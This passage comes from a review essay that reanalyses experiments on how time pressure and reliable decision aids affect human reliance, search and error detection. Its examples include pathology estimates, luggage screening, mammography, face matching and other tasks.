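Reversals can become more severe without becoming more frequent, because an estimate that crosses 25% counts as one reversal however far past it goes. Suppose that a sample has 15% tumour cells, a pathologist's own estimate is 20%, and the aid's is 60%. If she moves 40% of the way towards the aid's estimate, she answers 36%, which is 21 points too high. If she moves half the way when hurried, she answers 40%, which is 25 points too high. Either answer counts as one reversal. Time pressure would add a reversal only if the extra movement caused an estimate to cross 25%.

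Rosbach and colleagues reported in their first paper that reliance in these 38 cases was also higher under the countdown, at 0.65 compared with 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The higher reliance can explain only part of the difference in severity. When the aid's number is 40 points from a person's own, moving an extra 0.07 of the distance towards it changes the answer by about 3 points, but the average error rose by more than 8. The rest may have come from worse judgements of the tissue or from which images produced the reversals.

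With so few cases, chance is also a serious possible explanation for the increase in severity. The errors varied widely within each group of 19, with standard deviations of about 17 and 21 points. A rough 95% confidence interval for the increase, calculated from these figures, is about −4 to +21 points. This calculation treats the 38 cases as independent, although several may have come from the same person or the same misleading image. Rosbach and colleagues did not run a significance test on these cases.

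The equal counts are almost as uncertain. By a similar calculation, the data are compatible with a true rise or fall of about four percentage points, so time pressure could have raised the rate from 7% to 11% without the experiment detecting it. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few cases to find a difference in frequency.

### Did reliance really rise?

Reliance over all the aided estimates averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.017) and is the clearest sign in the experiment that hurried people relied more on the aid. It depends on the version of the weight of advice that ignores the direction of a change, applied here to a person's first estimate and the one they gave two weeks later:

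reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − first| + |final − advice|)

The formula counts any change in a person's estimate as a response to the aid, but people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, even without advice.

A pathologist who ignores the aid completely can appear to rely on it more when she is hurried. For example, she might think an image has about 40% tumour cells when the aid's estimate is 60%. With plenty of time, she answers 38% in the first round and 42% in the second, so her reliance score is 4 ÷ (4 + 18), or 0.18. When she is hurried, her estimates are less consistent, and she answers 34% and then 46%. Her score is then 12 ÷ (12 + 14), or 0.46, which is more than double.

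This could have happened in the experiment because participants seem to have judged the same images under the countdown in both rounds. Their hurried first estimates had slightly larger errors on average. The same problem affects the count of reversals, since an estimate close to the 25% threshold can cross it between rounds even if the aid has no influence.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured the aid's influence with a statistical model that predicts each final estimate from the person's first estimate and the aid's number. Over the whole experiment, the first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the aid's number 0.44. These weights were 0.57 and 0.41 without the countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it. Unlike the reliance formula, the model accounts for the direction in which people changed their estimates.

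But inconsistent first estimates can distort this model as well. It uses a person's first estimate to stand for what they see in the image two weeks later. If the first estimate is a poor guide to that, the aid's number also helps predict what the person sees, because the aid and the person are responding to the same cells. The model's estimate of the aid's influence then includes some of the person's own judgement.

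The size of this distortion can be worked out under simple assumptions. Suppose that a person's errors are unrelated to the aid's and to their own errors in the other round, and that the true percentages vary widely between images. If the person really gives the aid a weight of w, the model will find a weight of about

w + (1 − w) × s² ÷ (s² + a²)

where s is the standard deviation of the errors in the person's first estimates and a is the standard deviation of the aid's errors. Let w be 0.3 throughout, and a be 15 points. If s is 8 points when the person has plenty of time and 10 when hurried, the weight in the model rises from about 0.46 to 0.52. That is close to the increase that Rosbach and colleagues found, but the person's real reliance hasn't changed.

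These numbers are invented, and people's errors are probably related from one round to the next, because some pathologists consistently estimate too high or too low. That would reduce the distortion. The calculation shows that a modest loss of consistency could produce an apparent increase of similar size, but it doesn't show that the observed increase was an illusion. A second unaided round, both with and without a countdown, would have settled this by measuring how much estimates shift without advice.

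Even a real increase in reliance could have been sensible. If the person's and the aid's errors each average out to zero and are unrelated, the best weight to give the aid is s² ÷ (s² + a²), the same fraction as in the formula above. This weight is 0.5 when the two are equally accurate. In the experiment, the countdown raised the average unaided error by about 13%. If s rises by 13% and a stays the same, the best weight rises to 0.56, an increase about as large as the observed one. A pathologist who relied 0.06 more on the aid under time pressure might have been allowing for the decline in her own accuracy.

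Rosbach and colleagues describe the aid's overall influence as anchoring, a tendency to give too much weight to a number one has just seen. They tested for this by checking whether final estimates shifted systematically towards the aid's number, but making good use of good advice would also produce that shift. Better evidence of a bias is that participants moved towards the aid's estimate even when it was less accurate than their own initial estimate. They moved less in those cases, which suggests that they could partly recognise poor advice.

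### When the aid shares the person's mistake

An aid can also do harm when its error matches the user's own. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach and colleagues looked for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. They expected pathologists to accept the aid's wrong estimate more readily when it resembled their own wrong estimate, and time pressure to strengthen this tendency.

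The researchers selected 216 cases in which the final estimate was more than five points off and the person's first estimate, the aid's estimate and the final estimate were all too high or all too low. In these cases, the final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the aid's estimate for each additional point between the aid's estimate and the person's first.

That result alone does not demonstrate confirmation bias. A person who always moves 39% of the way towards the aid's number, however close it is to her own estimate, will always keep 61% of the original distance. Rosbach and colleagues therefore also compared cases where the aid's number was within 15 points of the first estimate with cases where it was further away. Participants gave the aid's number a weight of 0.60 in the close cases and 0.43 in the distant ones. They also felt more confident in the close cases, averaging 3.87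 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24.

These findings fit confirmation bias, but the difference in weights is very uncertain. When the aid's estimate is close to the person's own, it is hard to determine statistically which of the two the final answer followed. The weight of 0.60 has a standard error of 0.17, so its difference from 0.43 could easily be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues also selected the close cases more strictly, keeping only those in which the final estimate was wrong in the same direction as the aid. This selection favours cases in which people had followed the aid.

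Time pressure appeared to weaken confirmation bias. The coefficient, 0.61 overall, was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that hurried pathologists accepted more of the aid's advice whether or not it agreed with their own judgment, so that automation bias overshadowed confirmation bias.

However, for this comparison they repeated only the initial analysis, which cannot separate confirmation bias from a fixed weight on the aid. The coefficient would fall from 0.65 to 0.56 if people simply went 44% of the way towards the aid instead of 35%. The fall is therefore largely the same finding as the increase in reliance, and the same inconsistency in first estimates could have contributed to it. It could also be due to chance, because the difference of 0.09 is only about 1.4 times its standard error.

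### Experience and confidence

More experienced pathologists relied less on the aid. Rosbach and colleagues divided experience into four bands, from under five years to more than 15, and found that reliance was about 0.06 lower with each step up, which implies a difference of about 0.18 between the top and bottom bands. Only two people were in the bottom band, so the estimate is weak evidence about beginners.

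Experienced pathologists may trust their own judgement more, and they may be right to do so if it is better than the aid's. Rosbach and colleagues point out that these pathologists could also be neglecting good advice. Alternatively, experience may make people more consistent from one round to the next, which would lower their reliance scores even if they used the aid just as much. The analysis did not include the countdown, so it cannot show whether experience protects people from the effects of time pressure.

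Participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale after every estimate. Those who had been more confident about an image when working alone relied slightly less on the aid, by about 0.03 for each point of confidence, but this result was on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.050). Similarly, participants in Hua and colleagues' face-matching study switched to the aid's answer most often when their own first answer had been a guess.

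By contrast, reliance was about 0.08 higher for each additional point of confidence in the aided round. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by the aid may follow it more closely. The reverse is equally plausible, because participants rated their confidence after answering, and an answer that matched the aid's gave them a reason to feel sure. Average confidence rose from 3.30 alone to 3.64 with the aid, although the aid made substantial errors on about half the images.

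Loss of confidence is unlikely to explain any increase in reliance under time pressure. In the aided round, the pathologists' average confidence was almost the same with the countdown (3.63) as without it (3.65).

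## Why do people search less when a reliable aid is present?

In the 2021 luggage experiment, people uncovered slightly less of a harmless bag when they had the aid. This could be good judgement, since a weapon is much less likely after a "no threat" label and there is less to gain from searching. It could also be complacency, where people stop paying attention because the aid has seldom failed. Both would shorten the search, but they predict different behaviour when the aid's accuracy, the consequences of a mistake or the time limit changes.

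### What a label does to the odds

Half of the bags in Rieger and colleagues' luggage experiment held a weapon. In every 60 bags, the aid labelled 23 "no threat", and one of those held a weapon. A "no threat" label therefore lowered the chance of a weapon from 50% to about 4%. The aid labelled the other 37 bags "threat", and 29 of those held a weapon, so a "threat" label raised the chance to about 78%.

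Weapons are far rarer in real luggage. The same error rates can be applied to any mix of bags with the rule

odds after the label = odds before × (share of weapons that get the label ÷ share of harmless bags that get it)

For "no threat", the multiplier is (1/30) ÷ (22/30), or 1/22. For "threat", it is (29/30) ÷ (8/30), or about 3.6.

| | Weapon in half of all bags | Weapon in 1 of 1,000 bags |
|---|---|---|
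| Before the label | 50% | 0.1% |
| After "no threat" | 4.3% (1 in 23) | 0.0045% (about 1 in 22,000) |
| After "threat" | 78% (29 in 37) | 0.36% (about 1 in 277) |

Suppose a screener spends five seconds on each bag and 1 in 1,000 bags contains a weapon. Without labels, she searches for about 83 minutes for every weapon that passes in front of her. The search time per weapon falls to 23 minutes among bags labelled "threat" and rises to about 30 hours among bags labelled "no threat". Whether those 30 hours are worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a weapon.

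### When stopping early makes sense

A screener can stop partway through a bag, as in Chun and Wolfe's model. Take a hypothetical screener who inspects four objects a second in a bag of 20, most suspicious first, and recognises any knife she looks at. Half of all knives are among the first four objects she checks, 25% among the next four, then 12%, 8% and 5%. If she has found nothing so far, the chance that the next second reveals a knife is

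Pq ÷ (1 − PQ)

where P is the chance of a knife after the label, q is the share of knives found in that second's objects, and Q is the share found in the objects she has already checked. The table uses the luggage aid's error rates, with a knife in half of all bags.

| Second of searching | No aid | After "no threat" | After "threat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 25% | 2.2% | 39% |
| 2nd | 17% | 1.1% | 32% |
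| 3rd | 10% | 0.5% | 23% |
| 4th | 7% | 0.4% | 20% |
| 5th | 5% | 0.2% | 15% |

Suppose a screener keeps searching a bag as long as each extra second gives her at least a 1% chance of finding a knife. She searches the whole bag when she has no aid or the aid labels it "threat", but stops after two seconds when the label is "no threat". If missing a knife becomes ten times as serious, a 0.1% chance is enough to keep her searching, and she searches the whole of every bag, whatever the label.

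Time pressure can shrink this effect when it comes from a countdown and enlarge it when it comes from a queue. With a countdown of three seconds per bag, she searches for three seconds without the aid and two after "no threat". The label saves her one second instead of three, because the countdown has already cut the other two. With a long queue and no countdown, she can spend each second saved on another bag, so she may require a higher chance of finding a threat before she keeps searching. If she requires a 3% chance, she still searches unaided bags fully but doesn't search "no threat" bags at all. The luggage experiment used a countdown, so sensible stopping gives no reason to expect the aid to shorten hurried searches more.

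Participants in Rieger and colleagues' study had a small incentive to stop searching early. They received course credit or nine euros for a session of about an hour, and each key press started the next trial, so they could finish sooner by answering quickly. The aid reduced the area they uncovered on harmless bags by less than a tenth, which is a much smaller reduction than the one in the example and can be explained without inattention.

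The participants did not know the 1-in-23 figure, however. They could learn how often green circles were wrong only by searching bags with green circles. An old rule for such estimates, due to the mathematician Laplace, puts the chance that the next label is wrong at

(wrong labels so far + 1) ÷ (labels so far + 2)

After ten correct green circles and no wrong ones, the estimated chance that the next one is wrong is 1 in 12. After 21 it is 1 in 23. People who follow this rule will search less and less as a session goes on, even though the aid hasn't changed, so a gradual decline in searching does not by itself show that their attention has drifted. If the 22nd green circle is wrong, the estimate returns to 1 in 12. One failure thus undoes the effect of about ten successes, which fits Manzey and colleagues' finding that an aid's failures affect people more strongly than its successes.

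### Complacency

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attributes reduced checking to how people distribute their attention. People with several tasks shift attention away from the one the aid seems to be handling. As long as the aid works, this neglect has no bad consequences, so nothing corrects the habit. The review reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that practice alone does not remove it. It also argues that people accept an aid's wrong advice partly because they have stopped attending to the evidence.

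*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* turns this explanation into a simulated learning model. The model reproduces several experimental findings, including the decline in monitoring and the effect of occasionally handing the task back to the person. This supports the idea that simple learning can produce complacency, but it cannot show that people in a particular experiment were complacent.

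Direct evidence comes from experiments that recorded what people checked before accepting an aid's wrong diagnosis. In the earlier studies with the simulated life-support system, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and those who had never seen the aid fail in training were more likely to skip checks.

Manzey and colleagues' own first experiment complicates this. They trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults in the system. Fourteen then worked alone, and 42 had one of three aids. The students with aids were told that the diagnoses were highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should check them. Each aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over three 40-minute blocks, then misdiagnosed one. Of the 42 students with aids, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

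Before the failure, the students with aids checked an average of 93.5% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, and this figure stayed stable across the blocks. They dropped only readings that were useful but not necessary. They also checked a little less when checking was harder, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. Both changes look like sensible ways to save effort.

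But 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to expose it. They spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the mistake slowed down. Sensible stopping explains why someone might skip a reading, but not why they would open one and fail to use it. Some of the 11 may have noticed the contradiction and believed the aid anyway, after 18 correct diagnoses. Their speed makes this less likely, since a person weighing conflicting evidence would usually take longer.

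Alberdi (2009) warns against using complacency as the default explanation, and argues that many undesired effects of computer help come from decision-making under uncertainty and depend on the individual case, the person's skill and the design of the aid. A person who isn't sure whether a shadow is a tumour may reasonably treat the lack of a computer prompt as evidence that it isn't, which is different from not looking.

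Calling people complacent also requires a standard for how much they should have checked. Manzey and colleagues had one because each fault had a known set of readings that confirmed or refuted it. Nobody has worked out an equivalent for luggage. Uncovering 40% of a bag after a green circle might be careless or reasonable, depending on what was in the remaining 60% and how serious a miss would be.

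### Evidence that could separate the two

A sensible searcher searches more when the aid misses more. The pilots in Wickens and colleagues' study did this to some extent. They looked at the gauges least with the perfect alert and most with the alert that often missed failures. They had been told which kind of error to expect, so they may not have learned to adjust from experience. With an alert that missed only one failure in ten but raised more false alarms, pilots spent 11.3% of their viewing time on the gauges, which was not significantly different from the 13% spent by pilots without an alert.

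The alert that missed failures still sounded for seven in ten of them, so a failure was less likely when it was silent. A sensible pilot would therefore have checked the gauges somewhat less than a pilot with no alert, but the pilots with this alert checked more. The extra checking did not help them detect more gauge failures. They also reported only 61% of the small objects hidden on the ground, compared with 89% for pilots without an alert, although the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.10). The pilots seem to have distrusted the alert so much that they ignored the information it still provided. Neither good judgement nor complacency explains their behaviour well.

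Another test is to compare bags given a red circle with bags given a green one. A sensible luggage screener shortens her search only after a green circle, and may search longer than usual after a red one if she hasn't found the weapon. Someone whose attention has drifted would search less carefully after either. Rieger and colleagues did not separate their results by the colour of the circle, but their data are public, so other researchers could make the comparison.

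Experimenters could also vary the penalty for a miss while keeping the aid the same. If people search less because continuing isn't worth the effort, a large penalty for missed weapons should restore the search at once. If their attention has drifted, the penalty may make them move the window over more of the bag without noticing more of what is in it. Accountability may work like a penalty. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), breast-imaging researcher Jessie Gommers said that radiologists who use AI need to feel accountable for their own decisions.

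Experimenters could test complacency more cleanly by telling people the aid's exact accuracy at the start and showing them that the figure was true. People would then learn nothing new about the aid from its successes, so they would have no reason under Laplace's rule to search less over time. If their search still declined, that would suggest complacency, unless people without an aid declined just as much, which would suggest ordinary fatigue.

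Ratings from the luggage experiment provide little evidence that time pressure increased trust in the aid. On a four-point scale, the 10-second group rated the aid's reliability at 2.73 on average, and the 5-second group rated it at 2.43. The 5-second group also found the aid less useful (2.68 compared with 3.15). These differences were smaller than the spread within each group, so they may be due to chance. The aid did not clearly make the work easier for the 5-second group either. Its average effort rating was 15.25 with the aid and 13.85 without it, compared with 10.64 and 12.20 for the 10-second group.

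### Why experiments rarely catch the harm

Searching less does little damage when the aid has flagged the weapon, because the label itself prompts the person to keep looking. The damage falls on the weapons that the aid misses, for which the person is the only safeguard. The share of all weapons detected is

hD₁ + (1 − h)D₀

where h is the share of weapons that the aid flags, D₁ is the share of flagged weapons that the person catches, and D₀ is the share of unflagged weapons that the person catches.

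Suppose a screener catches 90% of weapons on her own. With an aid that flags 29 of every 30 weapons, she catches 92% of the flagged ones but only 60% of the unflagged ones, because she stops searching early when the aid shows "no threat". Her overall detection rate rises from 90% to about 91%, even though she catches a third fewer of the weapons that the aid misses.

Researchers can see the loss only by analysing the aid's misses separately, and a reliable aid misses very few targets. Each participant in the luggage experiment encountered only two misses. If unhurried people caught 90% of the weapons the aid missed and hurried people caught 80%, an experiment would need about 200 aid misses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even with independent responses. At two misses per person, that means about 100 people in each group, compared with the 24 and 21 whom Rieger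 and colleagues analysed.

Making the aid miss more weapons would produce more data, but it would also give people more reason to search the bags it cleared. If it missed 10 of every 30 weapons and still correctly cleared 22 harmless bags, 10 of the 32 bags labeled "no threat" (31%) would contain a weapon. A sensible person would search those bags thoroughly, and the reduction in search that the experiment was meant to study might disappear.

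Researchers can instead let an aid work correctly for a long time and study its first failure, as Manzey and colleagues did. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues used this method in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* to compare wrong advice with missing advice. This method also needs many participants, because each person can experience only one first failure and may treat the aid differently after noticing it.

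### Where people look when a computer marks the image

Medical studies can examine the problem more directly because many aids mark specific places on the image. Researchers can then measure how much of the rest of the image people inspect and how often they miss unmarked targets.

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, tracked the eyes of 47 people without medical training as they searched for targets hidden in visual noise. Some had a simulated detection system that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In both experiments, people with the marks inspected a smaller share of the search area than people without them. In the first, the marks improved detection overall, but people missed unmarked targets more often than they missed comparable targets without the system. In the second, where the marks gave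 information about what an item was instead of where to look, people with the marks did not miss significantly more unmarked targets, even though they inspected less of the area.

Marks do not always save time. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes an eye-tracking study of bowel CT scans in which marks drew readers' attention to polyps sooner but led them to spend longer on the scans.

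In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, radiologists reading mammograms with a more recent AI aid looked at lesions for longer, covered less of the breast and were more accurate than without it. According to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*, 12 radiologists read images from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, and the aid scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

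The lower coverage could mean that they wasted less time on healthy tissue, but AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports the researchers' concern that AI advice could steer radiologists' eyes and encourage automation bias. Rarity may add to the problem. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, notes that cancers are harder to spot when they are rare, and that Dutch screening detected cancer in only 0.72% of participants in 2024. Cancer is even rarer among mammograms with low AI scores, so radiologists may be especially likely to overlook the cancers that the aid misses.

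Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found that radiologists searched more of the lungs when an aid correctly marked the lesion. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers placed boxes on the images to imitate an aid that is right on 80% of abnormal images (its sensitivity) and 80% of normal ones (its specificity). Compared with reading without boxes, a correct box helped the radiologists find the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

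The order of the sessions may explain some of this increase. All three radiologists read the images with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later, so they may have searched more in the first session because the task was new. The eye-movement analysis included only images on which the box was right, so it can't show whether a radiologist neglected the lungs when there was no box.

Twelve of the X-rays contained a lesion but no box. The table compares how many of these each radiologist got right with how much of the lungs they typically covered on the correctly marked images.

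| | Lungs covered, without boxes | Lungs covered, with boxes | Unmarked lesions, without boxes | Unmarked lesions, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 68% | 86% | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Radiologist 2 | 47% | 53% | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Radiologist 3 | 62% | 74% | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Only Radiologist 2 did worse on unmarked lesions with the aid. The other two did slightly better, so an average over all three would have hidden most of the loss. Radiologist 2 was also the fastest reader, typically taking 5.2 seconds on a correctly marked image while the others took 13 to 15. This radiologist accepted most of the false boxes, wrongly calling 10 of 12 healthy images abnormal, compared with 5 when there were no boxes.

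Yet relying on the absence of a box raised Radiologist 2's score. Of the 60 images without a box, 48 were healthy. This radiologist judged 39 of the 60 correctly in the unaided session and 49 in the aided one, clearing 16 more healthy images but missing six more lesions. Despite the higher score, the strategy was a bad one if missing a lesion is much worse than a false alarm, as it usually is in medicine.

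The largest drop in detection of unmarked targets comes from a study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, published in July 2026. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers judged 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI aid. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers detected a median of 71% without the aid and 39% with it.

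Their eye movements changed much less. On these cases, they made 0.44 fixations per second with the aid and 0.47 without it, and the fixations lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. If readers had detected fewer cancers only because they searched less of the image, they would have had to look at about 45% fewer of the cancers. Overall fixation rates don't show how many cancers they looked at, but such small changes suggest that readers often looked at a cancer and dismissed it, or did not take it in, much like the students who opened the right readings and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

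In this set of images, a missing AI mark was also a poor sign that a case was healthy. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and correctly cleared only 6 of the 20 healthy cases. If none of the 14 missed cancers had a mark elsewhere on the image, 70% of the unmarked cases were cancers, compared with 65% of the marked ones. A reader who knew this would not have been reassured by a missing mark, but readers probably brought their expectations from ordinary screening, where an unmarked mammogram almost never contains cancer. Those expectations could have misled them in the experiment.

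The readers also became less willing to call healthy images suspicious. On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, they were right 39% of the time with the aid and 21% without it. On one healthy mammogram, the AI's marks had scores of only 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who reported something suspicious fell from six to two. Low scores may have reassured them even where there was a mark. Some of the missed cancers could therefore have occurred because readers wanted stronger evidence before reporting anything suspicious throughout the second round, in addition to the effect of a missing mark.

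## Does it matter whether advice comes before or after the person's own judgement?

If a screener has to answer "present" or "absent" before she sees the aid's advice, a "no threat" label can't make her stop that first search early, and a mark can't draw her eyes away from the rest of the bag. Her first answer also shows what she would have decided alone. But answering twice takes longer, and a hurried person has little time to spare.

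The order may also change which answer a hurried person finds hardest to give up. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) summarise research on anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they meet and adjust away from it with effort. Hurried people may stop adjusting sooner. Hurrying should increase reliance on the aid if its answer comes first, but could make people cling to their own answer if they have already committed to one.

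Without time pressure, people who answer before seeing the aid's advice tend to follow it less, though they don't always perform better. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed less with the tool, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it, without necessarily making them better at judging the advice.

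In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians thought aloud while diagnosing cases. They were most accurate when AI advice came after their own diagnosis and least accurate without advice. Those who diagnosed first considered the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments on legal judgements. People who had already seen a wrong AI assessment judged less accurately than people who had not yet seen it. Seeing a correct assessment first appeared to help in one experiment, but the benefit was not significant in the other, larger experiment.

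### Matching faces after a two-second look

Hua and colleagues gave people advice after they had made their own judgement, and varied how long they could look at the images. They recruited 129 adults in the United States online and showed them 78 pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person twice. Each pair disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered "same" or "different", saw the aid's answer beside their own, and answered again, with no time limit on either answer. In earlier studies, people with no time limit usually took 5 or 6 seconds per pair, so only the 2-second limit was clearly short.

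The advice came from a real face-recognition network that had judged all 78 pairs correctly. Hua and colleagues reversed its answer on six pairs, two for each viewing time, to make an aid that was right 92.3% of the time. They told participants this figure.

| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answer correct | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
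| Improvement, in percentage points | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| Answers changed, as a share of all pairs | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Answers changed, as a share of disagreements with the aid (estimate) | 49% | 50% | 47% |

The first row follows from the averages Hua and colleagues report. The last row also assumes that participants' first answers were right on about 45% of the pairs the aid got wrong, which is roughly what the other published figures imply.

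Participants gained significantly more from the advice at 2 seconds than at 10, and changed their answers significantly more often. Hua and colleagues conclude that time pressure increased reliance. They add that hurried people made more mistakes and so had more opportunities to change. The last row of the table suggests that these opportunities explain most of the increase. Participants initially disagreed with the aid on about 36% of pairs at 2 seconds and 32% at 10. If they had changed their answer in the same proportion of disagreements at both time limits, the share of changed answers would still have risen from 14.8% to about 17%.

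The larger benefit at 2 seconds doesn't require greater reliance either, because people with worse first answers gained more from deferring at the same rate. By the formula for random deference, someone who defers to the aid in half of all disagreements ends up midway between their own accuracy and the aid's. The midpoints here are about 77.6%, 78.9% and 80.0%, all within half a percentage point of participants' scores.

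Participants switched to the aid's answer more often when they were less sure of their own. When the aid was right and they were wrong, they switched roughly 70% of the time if their first answer had been a guess, 45% if they had chosen "probably" and 28% if they had chosen "definitely". But their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. "Definite" first answers were right only 74% of the time, and when one of them conflicted with the aid's answer, the aid was right in at least four cases out of five. Participants knew how accurate the aid was, and could have scored 92.3% by always accepting its advice.

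### Six wrong answers

On the pairs that the aid got wrong, participants' accuracy fell after they saw its advice, by 44% of its starting value with a viewing time of 2 seconds, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10 seconds. The fall did not differ significantly between viewing times (p = 0.29), although Hua and colleagues had predicted that hurried people would accept more of the aid's errors.

This result can't show that hurrying is harmless, because each participant saw only two wrong recommendations at each viewing time, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge. Their test also compared the fall in accuracy in percentage points. Hurried participants probably had fewer correct first answers to lose on these pairs, so they could have been more willing to abandon a correct answer without their accuracy falling much more than that of unhurried participants.

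Participants at all three viewing times had trouble telling good advice from bad. Across the experiment, when they disagreed with the aid, they switched about half the time if it was right and about 40% of the time if it was wrong. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found a much wider gap. In one of their experiments, 86 people matched faces without a time limit. The aid was right 92.5% of the time and gave its answer only when it contradicted theirs. They switched in 59% of the disagreements where the aid was right and 16% of those where it was wrong.

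One possible reason for the difference is that the faces in Hua and colleagues' study disappeared before the advice came, so participants could weigh it only against their memory and how confident they felt. A screener or doctor who still has the image on the screen can recheck the place where she might have been wrong. The tasks also differed in difficulty. Kokje and colleagues' participants judged most pairs correctly at the first attempt. For the aid's errors, Hua and colleagues chose the pairs that were hardest for the network to classify, and these were probably hard for people too.

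The experiment is also limited as a test of reliance in the broad sense, because the faces vanished before the advice appeared. Participants could give the advice more weight than their own inspection, but the aid couldn't have led them to search less.

Hua and colleagues had already run a similar experiment with an easier set of faces. Its results pointed in the predicted direction but were not significant, despite a large sample. They suspected that participants had done too well alone to need much help, so they chose harder faces for the second experiment. They registered their plans for both experiments in advance, and their explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the published effect may appear only in tasks where people make many errors on their own.

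### Logic puzzles with a timer

Swaroop and colleagues used the same task to test advice given before and after people made their own judgement. People recruited online played doctors treating sick aliens. For each alien, they read a list of symptoms and a set of rules, then worked out which of several medicines treated the most symptoms. Some groups had an AI that recommended a medicine and gave a reason. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one, which earned half a point, 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

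In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked one 20-minute shift. Half of them saw two timers, one for the whole shift and one that recommended spending at most 60 seconds on each alien, though they could take longer. The table gives average results without and with the timers. Overreliance here is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants gave as their own final answer.

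| | Seconds per puzzle | Average score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| Advice first | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |

Without the timers, the order of the advice made no significant difference. With the timers, people who saw the advice first were faster and overrelied on it more than people who answered first, but the two groups had similar scores. Among people who saw the advice first, the timers significantly increased overreliance (p = 0.008).

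Some of that increase may have nothing to do with the advice. A hurried person can settle for the second-best medicine without help, and the unaided scores fell sharply. Swaroop and colleagues counted every answer that matched poor advice as overreliance, including those that would have matched anyway. The smaller rise among people who answered first suggests that the order mattered, but the researchers don't report directly testing whether the two rises differed. In another group, which received a random mixture of no advice, advice first and advice second, overreliance fell from 50% without the timers to 44% with them.

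The earlier experiment, with 159 people, produced a weaker result because the effect of time pressure carried over between shifts, a problem that affects other studies too. Each person worked four five-minute shifts, with the timers on in alternate shifts. When advice came first, overreliance was 51% without the timers and 56% with them, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.13). People who began without timers worked faster in their second untimed shift, after a timed one, than in their first. Their behaviour stayed much the same once the pressure had gone, as it did in Rice and colleagues' test with simulated targets.

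An experiment that gives everyone both time limits can therefore underestimate the effect of time pressure, because people carry habits from the hurried trials into the unhurried ones. Hua and colleagues used this design, as did Rieger and Manzey in their two luggage experiments. Rieger and colleagues avoided the problem in 2021 by testing each time limit on a separate group, but those groups were small.

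### Less time to weigh the advice

A countdown can also make people worse at using advice without making them rely on it more overall. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked about 300 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People score about 55% on this task, barely better than chance. Participants answered, saw an aid's verdict and answered again. In some trials, they earned a bonus for a correct answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds. The aid was right on exactly half of the reviews, though participants didn't know this.

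Haduong and Smith measured how often people corrected a wrong first answer after good advice, and how often they kept a correct first answer after bad advice. Under the time limit, both rates fell among people who saw explanations of the advice. The drop was clearest when ChatGPT wrote the explanation (p < 0.01 for both rates). ChatGPT justified whatever verdict the aid reached, so its explanations gave hurried readers little help in spotting wrong verdicts.

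Haduong and Smith attribute the decline to hurried people relying more on the AI, as one participant described doing. But greater reliance alone would have led people to accept more of the good advice as well as more of the bad. They accepted less of the good advice and more of the bad, which means they became worse at telling the two apart. In a statistical model covering all the groups, pressure was associated with accepting more wrong advice but had no clear effect on the use of correct advice.

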